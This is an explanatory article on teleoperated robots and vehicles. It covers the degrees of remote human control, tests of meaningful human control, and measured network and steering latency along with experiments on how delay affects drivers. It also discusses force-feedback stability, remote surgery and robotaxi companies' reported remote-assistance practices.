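# Teleoperated robots and vehicles as a way to keep humans in control of physical work

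## What teleoperation is and how much control it leaves to people

Teleoperation is the control or guidance of a machine by a person at a distance. It ranges from moving a submersible's arm with a joystick to advising a driverless taxi which way to go around a hole in the road. People first used it for work that was too dangerous or too far away to do in person. More recently, companies have used it for machines that can do most of a job by themselves but need help with the rest.

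Construction zones are a common place for self-driving cars to get stuck. When a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, reaches one that is new to it, a technician gets an alert, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*. The technician, who may be hundreds of miles away, uses a mouse to draw a new route, which is sent to the car. Zoox technician Marc Jennings said that he and his colleagues are "providing guidance" and are "not in full control of the vehicle," as quoted in Jalopnik's *It Takes An Army Of Engineers To Make Self-Driving Cars Actually Self-Drive*.

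The technician chose the route around the roadworks. The car steered and braked, and its software had raised the alert. Whether the technician controlled the car depends on details not given here, such as whether the car could have departed from the technician's route and what it would have done if the technician had been away from the desk.

### From hot cells to robotaxis

Inventors built wire-guided torpedoes in the 1870s, and in 1898 Nikola Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled boat, which he failed to sell to the US military. Machines for handling objects at a distance were first developed in the nuclear industry. In 1948 Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory developed the first mechanical master-slave manipulator. The operator stood behind shielding and moved a "master" arm. Steel tapes carried the motion to a "slave" arm inside the hot cell, the sealed room holding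 the radioactive material, and carried the forces back to the operator's hand. Goertz built an electric version in 1954. Without the tapes, and with closed-circuit television added, the operator could be any distance away, as the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*.

The US Navy then put manipulators on submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers. The Surveyor lunar landers showed on a real mission how badly signal delay hampers an operator, and from 1970 a Soviet team of five drove the rover Lunokhod 1 across the Moon from Earth. Pilots of the US military's Predator drone, in service from the 1990s, worked from a ground station, in later years often on another continent. Who is in control becomes a real question when a machine can carry on alone, and for most of this history the machines could do little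 without an operator.

### Degrees of human involvement

Engineers usually divide an automated vehicle's software into successive stages that sense the surroundings, plan a path and speed, and control the steering, throttle and brakes. A remote operator can intervene at any stage, and the stage largely determines what they can do.

| Degree | Who perceives | Who decides | Who moves the machine | If the person does nothing |
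|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The person, through cameras and other sensors | The person | The person | Nobody is in control; only a separate safety function can stop the machine |
| Shared control | The person, plus the machine's obstacle detection | The person, subject to override | The person, through a controller that can intervene | The controller may avert a collision but does not finish the job |
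| Remote assistance | The machine; the person looks at whatever is in doubt | Both | The machine | It waits, or finds a way on by itself |
| Remote monitoring | The machine, with the person watching | The machine, unless the person steps in | The machine | It carries on |
| Full autonomy | The machine | The machine | The machine | No one is on call; it carries on or stops itself |

In remote driving, an operator directly controls a road vehicle from a distance. The operator receives video over a mobile network and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguishes continuous remote driving, as when someone drives an empty shared car to its next customer, from event-based remote driving, in which an automated vehicle requests a driver for a difficult stretch.

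In this mode, what the vehicle does when the operator sends no command depends a good deal on design. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the operator sends the path a few metres at a time and the vehicle halts at the end of each piece unless another has arrived. A related system turns every movement of the wheel and pedals into a short planned path that ends at a standstill. Both systems stop the vehicle if the operator does nothing, which is probably the right default for a slow vehicle on a clear road. It is less obviously right elsewhere, because a stationary car can also do harm. In March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi that was picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance, as Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

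In shared control, a person drives the vehicle remotely while a controller on board checks their commands. The controller carries out commands it calculates to be safe and overrides the person when the vehicle is about to collide with something or leave the road. The vehicle must be able to detect obstacles, but it does not need to be able to plan a trip.

Majstorović and colleagues count several methods as remote assistance. In one, the operator clicks points on a camera image, and software joins them into a path. The vehicle follows the path at its own speed, deviating where its sensors detect an obstacle. In another, the operator picks one of several paths that the software has computed. In a third, the operator draws a polygon around a false obstacle so that the software reclassifies the area as free space. (The Zoox technician's line looks closest to the clicked points.) Compared with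 remote driving, these methods give the operator less work and are less sensitive to network delay, but they can fix fewer problems. A remote driver can get a car out of trouble when its perception and planning have both failed, whereas an operator with only the polygon tool can do little more than correct a mistaken obstacle.

The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is disputed. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing them by how the vehicle processes the person's input. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. If it feeds only into sensing or planning, and the software can still check it, replan or override it, the person is assisting. By this criterion, someone using a steering wheel and pedals could still be assisting, because the software might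 use the wheel movement only to classify a dark patch ahead as a shadow to drive over or an object to go round.

The criterion is clear but perhaps a little too simple for hard cases, and Shi and colleagues give an example. Suppose an assistant marks as drivable an area that the car's sensors had flagged as blocked. The car still steers, but it is now disregarding an object it had detected and operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues conclude that the assistant must watch continuously until the manoeuvre is over, which is a good part of a driver's burden.

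In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that a Waymo robotaxi that requests help could be seen as dropping, for some tens of seconds, to the level of automation at which a human must supervise the driving. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, takes the opposite view. Its safety chief said in February 2026 that the vehicle is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*.

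Specialists also disagree about how to classify remote monitoring. Majstorović and colleagues list it separately, with very limited means of intervention, such as triggering an emergency stop. Shi and colleagues include it in driving and assistance, arguing that nobody can watch well without knowing what to watch for. That is a fair psychological point, but monitoring should be a separate category when assessing control, because it changes what happens if the person doesn't respond. A moving machine keeps moving if the person monitoring it doesn't react, whereas a stopped car may stay stopped if a remote assistant doesn't answer.

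A fully autonomous machine works without anyone needing to watch, advise or take over. If it cannot continue, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that engineers design as a last resort. Robotaxis that call on remote staff are not fully autonomous, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Supervisory control

The theory behind the middle of the table is supervisory control, which Sheridan and William Ferrell introduced in 1967. In the strict definition that the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* takes from Sheridan, people program a computer from time to time and receive a steady flow of information back, while the computer closes the control loop by itself. A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with a goal, and correcting. An operator under direct control has to watch the work and make every correction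 by hand, whereas a supervisor leaves the fast corrections to the machine and uses the information it sends back to reprogram it in a slower cycle.

One example is a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks developed at MIT in the late 1970s. To teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator places the arm's hand on the nut, records the position, sets a grip force, records a half turn, and adds an instruction to pull. If the sensors register more than a set force against the pull, the nut is still on the thread, and the program loops back for another half turn. Otherwise the program ends, and another program can drop the nut in a box. After saving the sequence, the operator can run it by pressing one button. The operator chooses the task and when to start it, while the program determines after each half turn whether the nut is off.

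The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the master arm. But the operator's arm and the machine's arm would be in different positions at that moment, and manual work could not resume until they matched. Later systems have versions of this problem.

Sheridan's reasons for supervisory control were practical. It offered a way around signal delay, and it helped even without delay when preventing a collision or a dropped object required faster reactions than a distant operator has. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators perform underwater tasks at different degrees of automation. The term comes from the supervision of human staff, and the comparison also shows a weakness in the arrangement. Like supervisors of staff, remote operators know only what is reported to them, step in when something prompts them to, and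 can approve work they haven't checked.

### What should count as human control

It would be easy to say that a person controls a machine whenever a person is somewhere in the arrangement. That sets the bar too low to be of any use. A more demanding test has four parts:

1. The person has the information they need to judge the situation.
2. They have time to understand it and act before the outcome is fixed.
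3. They have authority, meaning that the machine carries out their decision, including a decision to stop.
4. Where it matters, the machine does not proceed without them.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems: a person's ability to control should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. Ability includes information, tools and time. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver with full authority but almost no ability. If the law then blames the driver, the driver's responsibility exceeds both, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call such a person a scapegoat.

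The fourth part distinguishes a person whose consent is required from one who is only available to help. It is also the most contestable part, because "where it matters" has to be defined for each kind of work. Entering a junction against a red light at a police officer's signal would presumably qualify, while choosing between two free lanes would not.

Waymo's arrangement is a useful test. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that remote staff do not continuously monitor the cars but respond to requests from the driving system, which can "use or reject" their advice. A car that has already stopped gives the assistant some time, so the second part may well hold. The third fails by design, at least for this kind of advice. As a narrow exception, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers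 in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had happened only in training.

The fourth part applies at most when the software registers its own uncertainty, because a car whose software misreads a scene with high confidence sends no request. The situations that trigger requests also change over time. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote assistant at the Chinese company Pony.ai who remembers when robotaxis stopped behind a parked vehicle and waited for guidance, whereas now they can usually drive around it unaided.

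The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which starts from the debate over autonomous weapons and sets two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or the facts did. Good results alone don't satisfy this condition. An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background may score perfectly on its test pictures, but it is responding to the snow rather than the animals.

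The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition. The same gap could arise between a robotaxi's engineers and a remote assistant.

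On both this account and the four-part test, having a person present isn't enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. That operator lacks information and time, so their own reasons can't influence what the system does.

The two tests differ on the third and fourth conditions. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the human need not be an operator. Designers, legislators and road planners can exercise control in advance, for example by giving automated vehicles separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. A driverless car with no remote staff could therefore pass their test but fail the four-part one. The four-part test is narrower and better suited to judging teleoperation, whose main appeal is that a person can act during the work. The field lacked methods for directly evaluating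 control in the broader sense, so *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of drivers in partly automated cars, combines behavioural data with questionnaires.

### Safer work and people in charge

A remote human can make work safer without keeping people in charge, and vice versa, but advocates of teleoperation often treat the claims about safety and control as one.

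Shared control is the clearest example of improving safety by reducing a person's authority, since it helps when the controller overrules the person. Letting Waymo's cars reject advice from remote assistants may be defensible for the same reason, because an assistant looking at a video feed can be wrong about the road. But people may also be overruled when they are right. After a power outage caused trouble for Waymo's cars, a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculated that remote assistants might have been in contact with the cars but unable to recommend anything the cars would accept.

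Human control does not guarantee safety. A remote driver with poor video and a lagging connection is fully in charge, but may be more dangerous than the software they replaced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct either: a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

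A claim that teleoperation is safer also needs to specify for whom. Goertz's manipulator protected the person holding the master arm. On public roads, a remote driver in an office is in no danger from the traffic, so the claim has to be about passengers, cyclists and everyone else nearby. The driver's distance does not by itself make them safer.

The two claims also need different evidence. Koopman asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination, and crash and injury records may in principle be enough to answer that, regardless of whether the person or the machine was in charge. Establishing which of them was in charge requires looking at what the machine does when the person disagrees with it or doesn't respond.

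## How delay limits remote control

A remote driver steers by an out-of-date image, even when the car obeys every command. The car has moved since the camera captured the image, and it will move further before the driver's response reaches the wheels. Delay therefore reduces the second thing a person needs for control, the time to act before the outcome is fixed.

### From the camera to the wheels

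Suppose a ball rolls into the road ahead of a remotely driven car. The car's camera captures a frame, and an onboard computer compresses it. A mobile network carries the frame to the operator's station (the uplink), where a second computer decodes it and a monitor displays it. The operator notices the ball, decides what to do and moves the wheel or a pedal. The station sends that movement back over the network as a command (the downlink). The car's computer passes the command to a motor, which operates the steering or the brakes.

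Engineers measure the machine's share of this cycle in two parts. Glass-to-glass latency is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time between the operator moving the steering wheel and the car's own steering moving in response. Their sum, the end-to-end latency, is the shortest time in which an operator can turn the wheel and see the result. Human reaction time adds to this delay. Network operators usually quote only the time data spend in the network, which is much shorter.

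In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the delay at once, with gyroscopes on the steering wheels of a research car and its remote station and a light sensor on the operator's monitor. With the car parked in Luxembourg, the median end-to-end latency was 516 milliseconds on a commercial 4G network and 498 on 5G.

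| Part of the cycle | Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-to-glass, 193 ms | Camera | about 120 ms |
| | Processing on the car | 39 ms |
| | Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| | Processing at the station | 10 ms |
| | Monitor | 8 ms |
| Motion-to-motion, 306 ms | Reading the operator's wheel | 2 to 5 ms |
| | Processing at both ends | about 20 ms |
| | Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
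| | Steering motor and its controller | about 270 ms |

The camera and steering figures were calculated by subtracting all the other delays from the total, so they are less certain than the rest. Still, the network accounted for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds, so a better camera and a quicker steering motor would have helped this car much more than a faster network.

Published latency figures are hard to compare because they depend on what the experimenters timed and how. In an earlier test, described in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) used magnets passing a fixed sensor instead of gyroscopes. They measured a median motion-to-motion latency of 931 milliseconds over 5G with the car parked, about three times the later figure. They attribute the difference to how the first method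 detected the start of a movement. The parked car also responded more slowly than the same car at 10 km/h, probably because stationary tyres resist turning.

Other measurements cover only part of the cycle. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured a glass-to-glass latency (the delay from camera to screen) of 150 to 160 milliseconds in the laboratory. A city test network in Modena added 2 to 3 milliseconds over roadside radio units and 18 to 20 over 5G. They conclude that the total of 162 to 178 milliseconds is low enough for safe remote driving, but it leaves out the steering, which was the slowest stage in Luxembourg. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured steering lags of up to 750 milliseconds in a real car. They consider their system safe only below 20 km/h.

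### How far the car travels

The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so in 300 milliseconds it travels 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres, about the length of a small car. At 10 mph (16 km/h) it travels 1.3 metres in the same time.

| Speed | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m |
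| 20 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 2.8 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

These distances add to those any driver covers while reacting and braking. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver in a car going 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres while reacting and another 13.8 while braking, or about 28 metres in all. A remote driver with 300 milliseconds of end-to-end latency needs 32 metres. From 10 mph, the remote driver needs only about 7 metres, because the distance covered during the delay and reaction is proportional to speed, and the braking distance is proportional to the square of speed.

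A low speed cap does much to reduce the danger from delay. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026, for his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its staff can take over a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph. A more flexible approach is to adjust the speed to the connection. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as latency rises, taking into account braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the curves on the route. However, the algorithm can only respond to delay that has already occurred, and mobile networks can get worse quickly.

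### Rare long delays

A connection can be unsafe for driving even when its average latency is low. Suppose the end-to-end latency is 150 milliseconds for 99% of the time and a full second for the other 1%. The average is under 160 milliseconds, but in an hour of driving the operator spends 36 seconds responding a second late. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during each one-second delay. The harm also grows faster than the delay. A car drifts a little within its lane if a correction arrives a tenth of a second late, but in a bend it may leave the road if the correction arrives a full second late.

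*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in Minneapolis that streamed recorded sensor data from a research vehicle over commercial 5G. It compares the results with industry targets for one-way delay of 100 milliseconds for video and 20 milliseconds for commands. Streaming from a single camera was feasible in most situations, but the slowest frames arrived late enough to be a safety concern.

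Most of the causes were ordinary features of city driving. Frame delay rose by about 48% when the radio signal went from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the phone switched between cells. The phone sometimes switched back and forth within 15 seconds as the car turned corners. Late frames also tended to delay the frames behind them. Four cameras and a laser scanner would need to upload about 309 megabits per second, but the uplink of the network that Fezeu and colleagues mainly used averaged 78. Phone companies built these networks for people who download far more than they upload, while a remotely driven car uploads far more than it downloads.

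Commands contain little data and arrived in about half the time the video took. Fezeu and colleagues considered selectively dropping video frames and using several phone networks at once. They expect both to reduce the worst delays but not to remove the underlying problem.

Variation in the delay is a separate problem from its length. An operator can learn to steer a fixed fraction of a second early, but not if the delay keeps changing. Software can hide the variation by holding back early video frames so that every frame is shown equally late, but then the operator always has the longer delay. The evidence that variation worsens driving is mixed. Several older studies found constant delay easier to handle. Neumeier could not confirm this in a simulator, although the comparison was weak because the variable delay was tested on a different road, and 17 of the 28 drivers complained that the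 variable delay was unpredictable. The case against rare long delays is stronger because it rests on a simple calculation of how far the vehicle travels during the delay.

### Experiments with people

The earliest well-known experiments involved delays of seconds, like those expected in space. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell had people use a remote manipulator with delays of roughly one to three seconds. They soon adopted a strategy that became known as "move and wait", in which they made a small movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. They remained accurate but took longer. Each wait added about one round-trip delay plus a reaction time, so the total time depended predictably on how many separate movements the task needed.

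The move-and-wait strategy works when the scene stays still during the delay, as when an operator is moving a block on a bench and pauses to see the result of the last movement. A car at 50 km/h keeps moving during the delay, so its remote driver has to steer on old information or slow down until the car can stop.

Much shorter delays also matter if the task is precise. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware asked eight people to hit targets on a screen with a mouse. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer than with almost no lag, and errors rose by 214%. The time added by the lag grew in proportion to the difficulty of the target, which they measured as the logarithm of its distance relative to its width. A small, distant target requires several corrections, and each has to wait for the screen to update.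 Lag presumably also hinders a remote driver more when steering between parked vans than when following an empty road.

For remote driving, the most often cited limit on delay is 300 milliseconds, and the usual source is a 2019 experiment that Neumeier reprints. Twenty-eight licensed drivers, all new to remote driving, used a simulator with three monitors and no other traffic. The experimenters added 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds in each direction, for an added round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds. The simulator itself contributed about another 66 milliseconds.

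The results depended on the task:

- In a slalom between pylons, a 300-millisecond round trip reduced the median speed from 20.1 to 17.9 km/h and made drivers steer more sharply. At 600 milliseconds the speed fell to 14.9 km/h, and drivers left their lane more often.
- On a winding road, lane keeping was significantly worse only at 600 milliseconds.
- In parking, delay made no measurable difference.

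Perceived workload rose at each step. Neumeier concludes that trained operators could probably manage a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds. That is reasonable, but it falls well short of establishing a safety limit, because 300 milliseconds is where untrained people began to drive worse on a demanding course with nothing to hit except pylons. Other writers have often repeated the figure without saying that it covers the round trip.

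In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), twenty people drove a simulated double lane change five times at each of seven delays, from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Their deviation from the ideal path hardly changed up to 300 milliseconds. It was higher at 400, though not significantly so. By 500 it had risen by about 60%, and by 900 it had more than tripled.

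Drivers slowed down as the delay grew to 300 or 400 milliseconds, but at longer delays they unexpectedly sped up. Lim and colleagues think they had given up on staying on the track and just wanted to reach the end. At the longest delays, drivers hit fewer cones than expected, but only because the car was often too far off the track to hit any. Experienced drivers did somewhat better at short delays but had no real advantage at long ones. It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to a real road, where giving up has consequences.

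In *Driving Through the Network* (2026), Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer tested 25 people in a simulator that already took 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering movement. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds and varied the video quality while participants dealt with the sort of situations in which automated cars fail, such as construction sites and a broken railway barrier. With the longer delay, drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often, a sign of overcorrection. Average speed did not change significantly. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6.

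That study does not show whether a car with a 200-millisecond loop would be safe, because nobody drove one. Its stress results are also hard to use. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues report that heart rate rose, but their table also shows a longer interval between heartbeats, which would mean a lower heart rate.

Together, these experiments suggest that driving begins to suffer between 300 and 500 milliseconds of total delay, and at shorter delays in tight manoeuvres. The research car in Luxembourg had a total delay of about 500 milliseconds under good conditions while parked. Trained operators may do better than students in a simulator, and commercial systems may be faster than research ones, but there isn't much published evidence on either.

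### Experiments with software controllers

Some tests of delay in remote driving use software in place of a human driver, so they don't show how delay affects human drivers. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had lane-keeping software remotely drive a simulated car at 30 km/h. They ran 180 drives, 30 under each condition, adding delay to the video, the commands or both.

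| Added video delay (one-way) | Added command delay (one-way) | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

The video took about 62 milliseconds without any added delay, so half the drives failed at a total delay of a little over 200 milliseconds. The mechanism is standard in control theory. The software detects an error late, keeps steering after the car has straightened up, and then has to correct the other way. With enough delay, the swings grow until the car leaves the lane. Where the delay occurs makes little difference. With an extra 225 milliseconds on the video alone, the car completed 11 drives, compared with 9 when the same delay was split between video and commands.

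People overcorrect for the same reason, but they also anticipate and can slow down. Khalil and Kwon's controller did not predict where the car would be and aimed for a constant speed, which is probably why it failed at delays that Lim's drivers handled without trouble. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) argues that a simple controller standing in for the operator cannot capture human prediction, adaptation and reaction delay. The study therefore added trials with people on a real wireless network, where signals took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle and 300 to come back. Software tests can show how instability sets in, but their thresholds should not be used as limits for human drivers.

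### Force feedback and unstable arms

Robot arms have a further problem if the operator is meant to feel what the arm touches, because forces sent over a network reach the hand late. The steel tapes of Goertz's first manipulator carried them back almost at once.

Suppose an operator pushes a remote gripper against a wall over a link with a 200-millisecond round trip. At first the operator feels nothing and keeps pushing, so the gripper presses harder than intended. Then the force signal arrives, and a motor in the handle throws the operator's hand back. The gripper pulls away from the wall a moment later, the force disappears, and the hand moves forward again. Each swing can be bigger than the last, until the arm is hammering the wall. A delayed picture is less dangerous in this respect because the operator can decide to wait before reacting to it, whereas the motor pushes the hand regardless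 of what the operator decides.

In terms of energy, the delayed link is putting out more than it takes in. Passivity methods prevent this by making sure that the link can store or absorb energy but never create it. Robert Anderson and Mark Spong laid the groundwork in *Bilateral Control of Teleoperators with Time Delay* (1989), and Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed it in *Stable Adaptive Teleoperation* (1991). In Niemeyer and Slotine's version, the two sides do not exchange velocity *v* and force *F* directly. They exchange two combinations of them, called wave variables:

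*u* = (*bv* + *F*) / √(2*b*)

*w* = (*bv* − *F*) / √(2*b*)

Here *b* is a constant the designer chooses. The power passing through the link, *Fv*, equals ½*u*² − ½*w*². The first term is power travelling from the operator to the robot, and the second is power coming back. A constant delay makes both arrive later without adding energy, so the link stays passive however long the delay is. If the delay varies, the waves can stretch or bunch up, and the designer needs further safeguards.

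Delay gives the operator a poorer sense of touch. With a one-way delay of *T*, slow movements through empty space feel as though the arm had gained a mass of about *bT*, and a rigid wall feels like a spring with a stiffness of about *b*/*T*. If *b* is 20 newton-seconds per metre and *T* is 0.1 seconds, the empty arm feels 2 kilograms heavier, and a steel wall seems to give by 5 centimetres when the operator leans on it with a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. A designer can double *b* to make the wall feel twice as stiff, but this also doubles the extra mass. Only a shorter delay reduces both defects. For delicate work, an operator may be better off with no force in the handle and the contact force displayed on a screen.

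### Surgery at a distance

Surgeons have nevertheless operated successfully across oceans. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and colleagues in New York used a surgical robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 54 minutes. The delay between the surgeon's movement and its appearance on the screen averaged 155 milliseconds over a dedicated fibre-optic connection. In 2025, Vipul Patel removed the prostate of a patient in Angola from a console in Florida. A randomised trial in China, published in *The BMJ*, compared remote and local robotic surgery in 72 patients with prostate or kidney conditions and found the two about equally reliable, but the trial was too small to reveal rare accidents.

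Delay is easier to manage in surgery than in driving, even though mistakes can be just as serious. The instruments move slowly. At 2 centimetres per second, they travel about 3 millimetres during a delay of 155 milliseconds. The surgeon can usually stop and wait, as Ferrell's operators did. The hospital can reserve and test a connection in advance, while a car depends on whatever signal is available along its route. A team at the bedside can also take over. This arrangement is expensive because it occupies both a surgeon and a local team with a single patient, so it is a weak precedent for a company that wants one remote worker to look after many robots.

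### What the robotaxi companies reported

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven American companies about the delay between their vehicles and their remote assistants. Markey's office published these one-way figures:

| Company | Average, one-way | Worst case, one-way |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | not published |
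| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| Tesla | none given | none given |

The lack of delay figures from Tesla matters most because its staff can drive the cars remotely. The other companies' figures are hard to interpret because the companies may not all have timed the same stages, and a worst-case delay means little without knowing how often it occurs.

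Markey's office compares these numbers with research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing the 2019 experiment. The comparison makes the companies look better than they should in one way, because the experiment's 300 milliseconds was a round trip, which a company with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way has already reached. It makes them look worse than they should in another, because the experiment tested only driving, which most of their staff do not do. The office says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

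There may be no single figure for acceptable delay. A remote driver keeps the car in its lane, so any delay affects the steering. When a remote assistant only gives advice, the car steers itself. If it is stopped and waiting for an answer, an extra 200 milliseconds adds little to the several seconds a person needs to understand the scene. It matters more whether the scene has changed since the assistant last looked, and whether the car will detect the change. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with actual conditions. Several companies also said that their cars would stop in a safe place if they could not reach an assistant in time, which may be adequate if the car can find a safe place to stop.

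Delay becomes important again once the car starts to move on an assistant's instruction. Shi and colleagues argue that the assistant has to watch the whole manoeuvre, and if so, a stop command is as urgent as pressing a brake pedal. Low speed is again the main protection. A Waymo car moving at 2 mph on a prompt from staff travels 1.2 metres during 300 milliseconds of delay and a second of reaction time.

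## How people and machines divide the work

Teleoperated systems usually deal with delay through some form of supervisory control, in which onboard software handles tasks that need an immediate response and a person handles those that can wait a few seconds. The software corrects a walking robot's balance hundreds of times a second, and brakes a car for a pedestrian when there isn't time to send video to a remote operator and get a command back. The person works out which lane a row of cones closes, or decides that a car may cross a solid line to get past a fallen tree.

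### What the person sends and what the machine can refuse

| Method | What the person sends | What the machine can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive display | Continuous steering or arm movements | Nothing |
| Shared control | Continuous steering or arm movements | A command that would cause a collision |
| Path or waypoints | A line or a series of points | Any stretch that its sensors find blocked |
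| Choice of manoeuvre | Approval of a proposed plan, or an alternative | To start or continue if the scene has changed |
| Yes-or-no question | One fact or one permission | To act on the answer if its sensors contradict it |

A predictive display leaves the person in direct control and is meant to hide the delay. In *The Phantom Robot* (1990), Antal Bejczy, Won Kim and Steven Venema drew a computer model of a robot arm over the delayed video of the real one. The drawn arm moved as soon as the operator moved the hand controller, and the real arm followed later, so the operator no longer had to stop after each move and wait to see the result. The same idea works for a car. Software calculates where the car will be when the next command takes effect, using its last known position and speed and the commands already on their way. At 20 km/h with half a second of total delay, the car will be 2.8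 metres ahead of its position in the video.

A predictive display calculates the movement of only the operator's own machine, so a cyclist who has swerved since the last camera frame still appears in the old place. These displays therefore work better for a robot arm in a room where nothing else moves than for a car in traffic.

In shared control, the software can do more than override a dangerous command. One design blends its own command with the person's all the time:

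*u* = *αu*ₕ + (1 − *α*)*u*ₘ

Here *u*ₕ is the person's command, *u*ₘ is the software's, and *α* is the person's share, between 0 and 1. Blending works well when the two commands roughly agree, as when an operator reaches for a cup and the software straightens the arm's path to the handle. It can fail badly when they disagree. If a driver steers 10 degrees left to pass a post and the software steers 10 degrees right, an equal blend sends the car straight into the post, although either command alone would have steered the car around it. Software that overrides only the dangerous commands avoids this problem.

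When a person draws a path for a car, the main danger is that the scene changes before the car drives it. Aurora's driverless trucks act on a person's suggestion only if the software can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company replies that Senator Markey's office published.

Choosing among manoeuvres is less work for the person, because the software has already done the planning. When a Motional robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends its remote staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area. May Mobility told Markey that its agents approve or suggest driving choices that may take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour. This is closer to permission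 than to advice, although the software can still delay, adjust or reject what the agent has approved. A person who receives a ready-made plan may approve it without looking for what the software missed.

A yes-or-no question is the easiest kind to answer, but it also most limits what the person can tell the car. Someone asked to confirm that a lane is closed cannot also report that the car has misread the traffic light, unless the interface allows it. A one-word answer can still have large consequences if the car relies on it to enter a junction.

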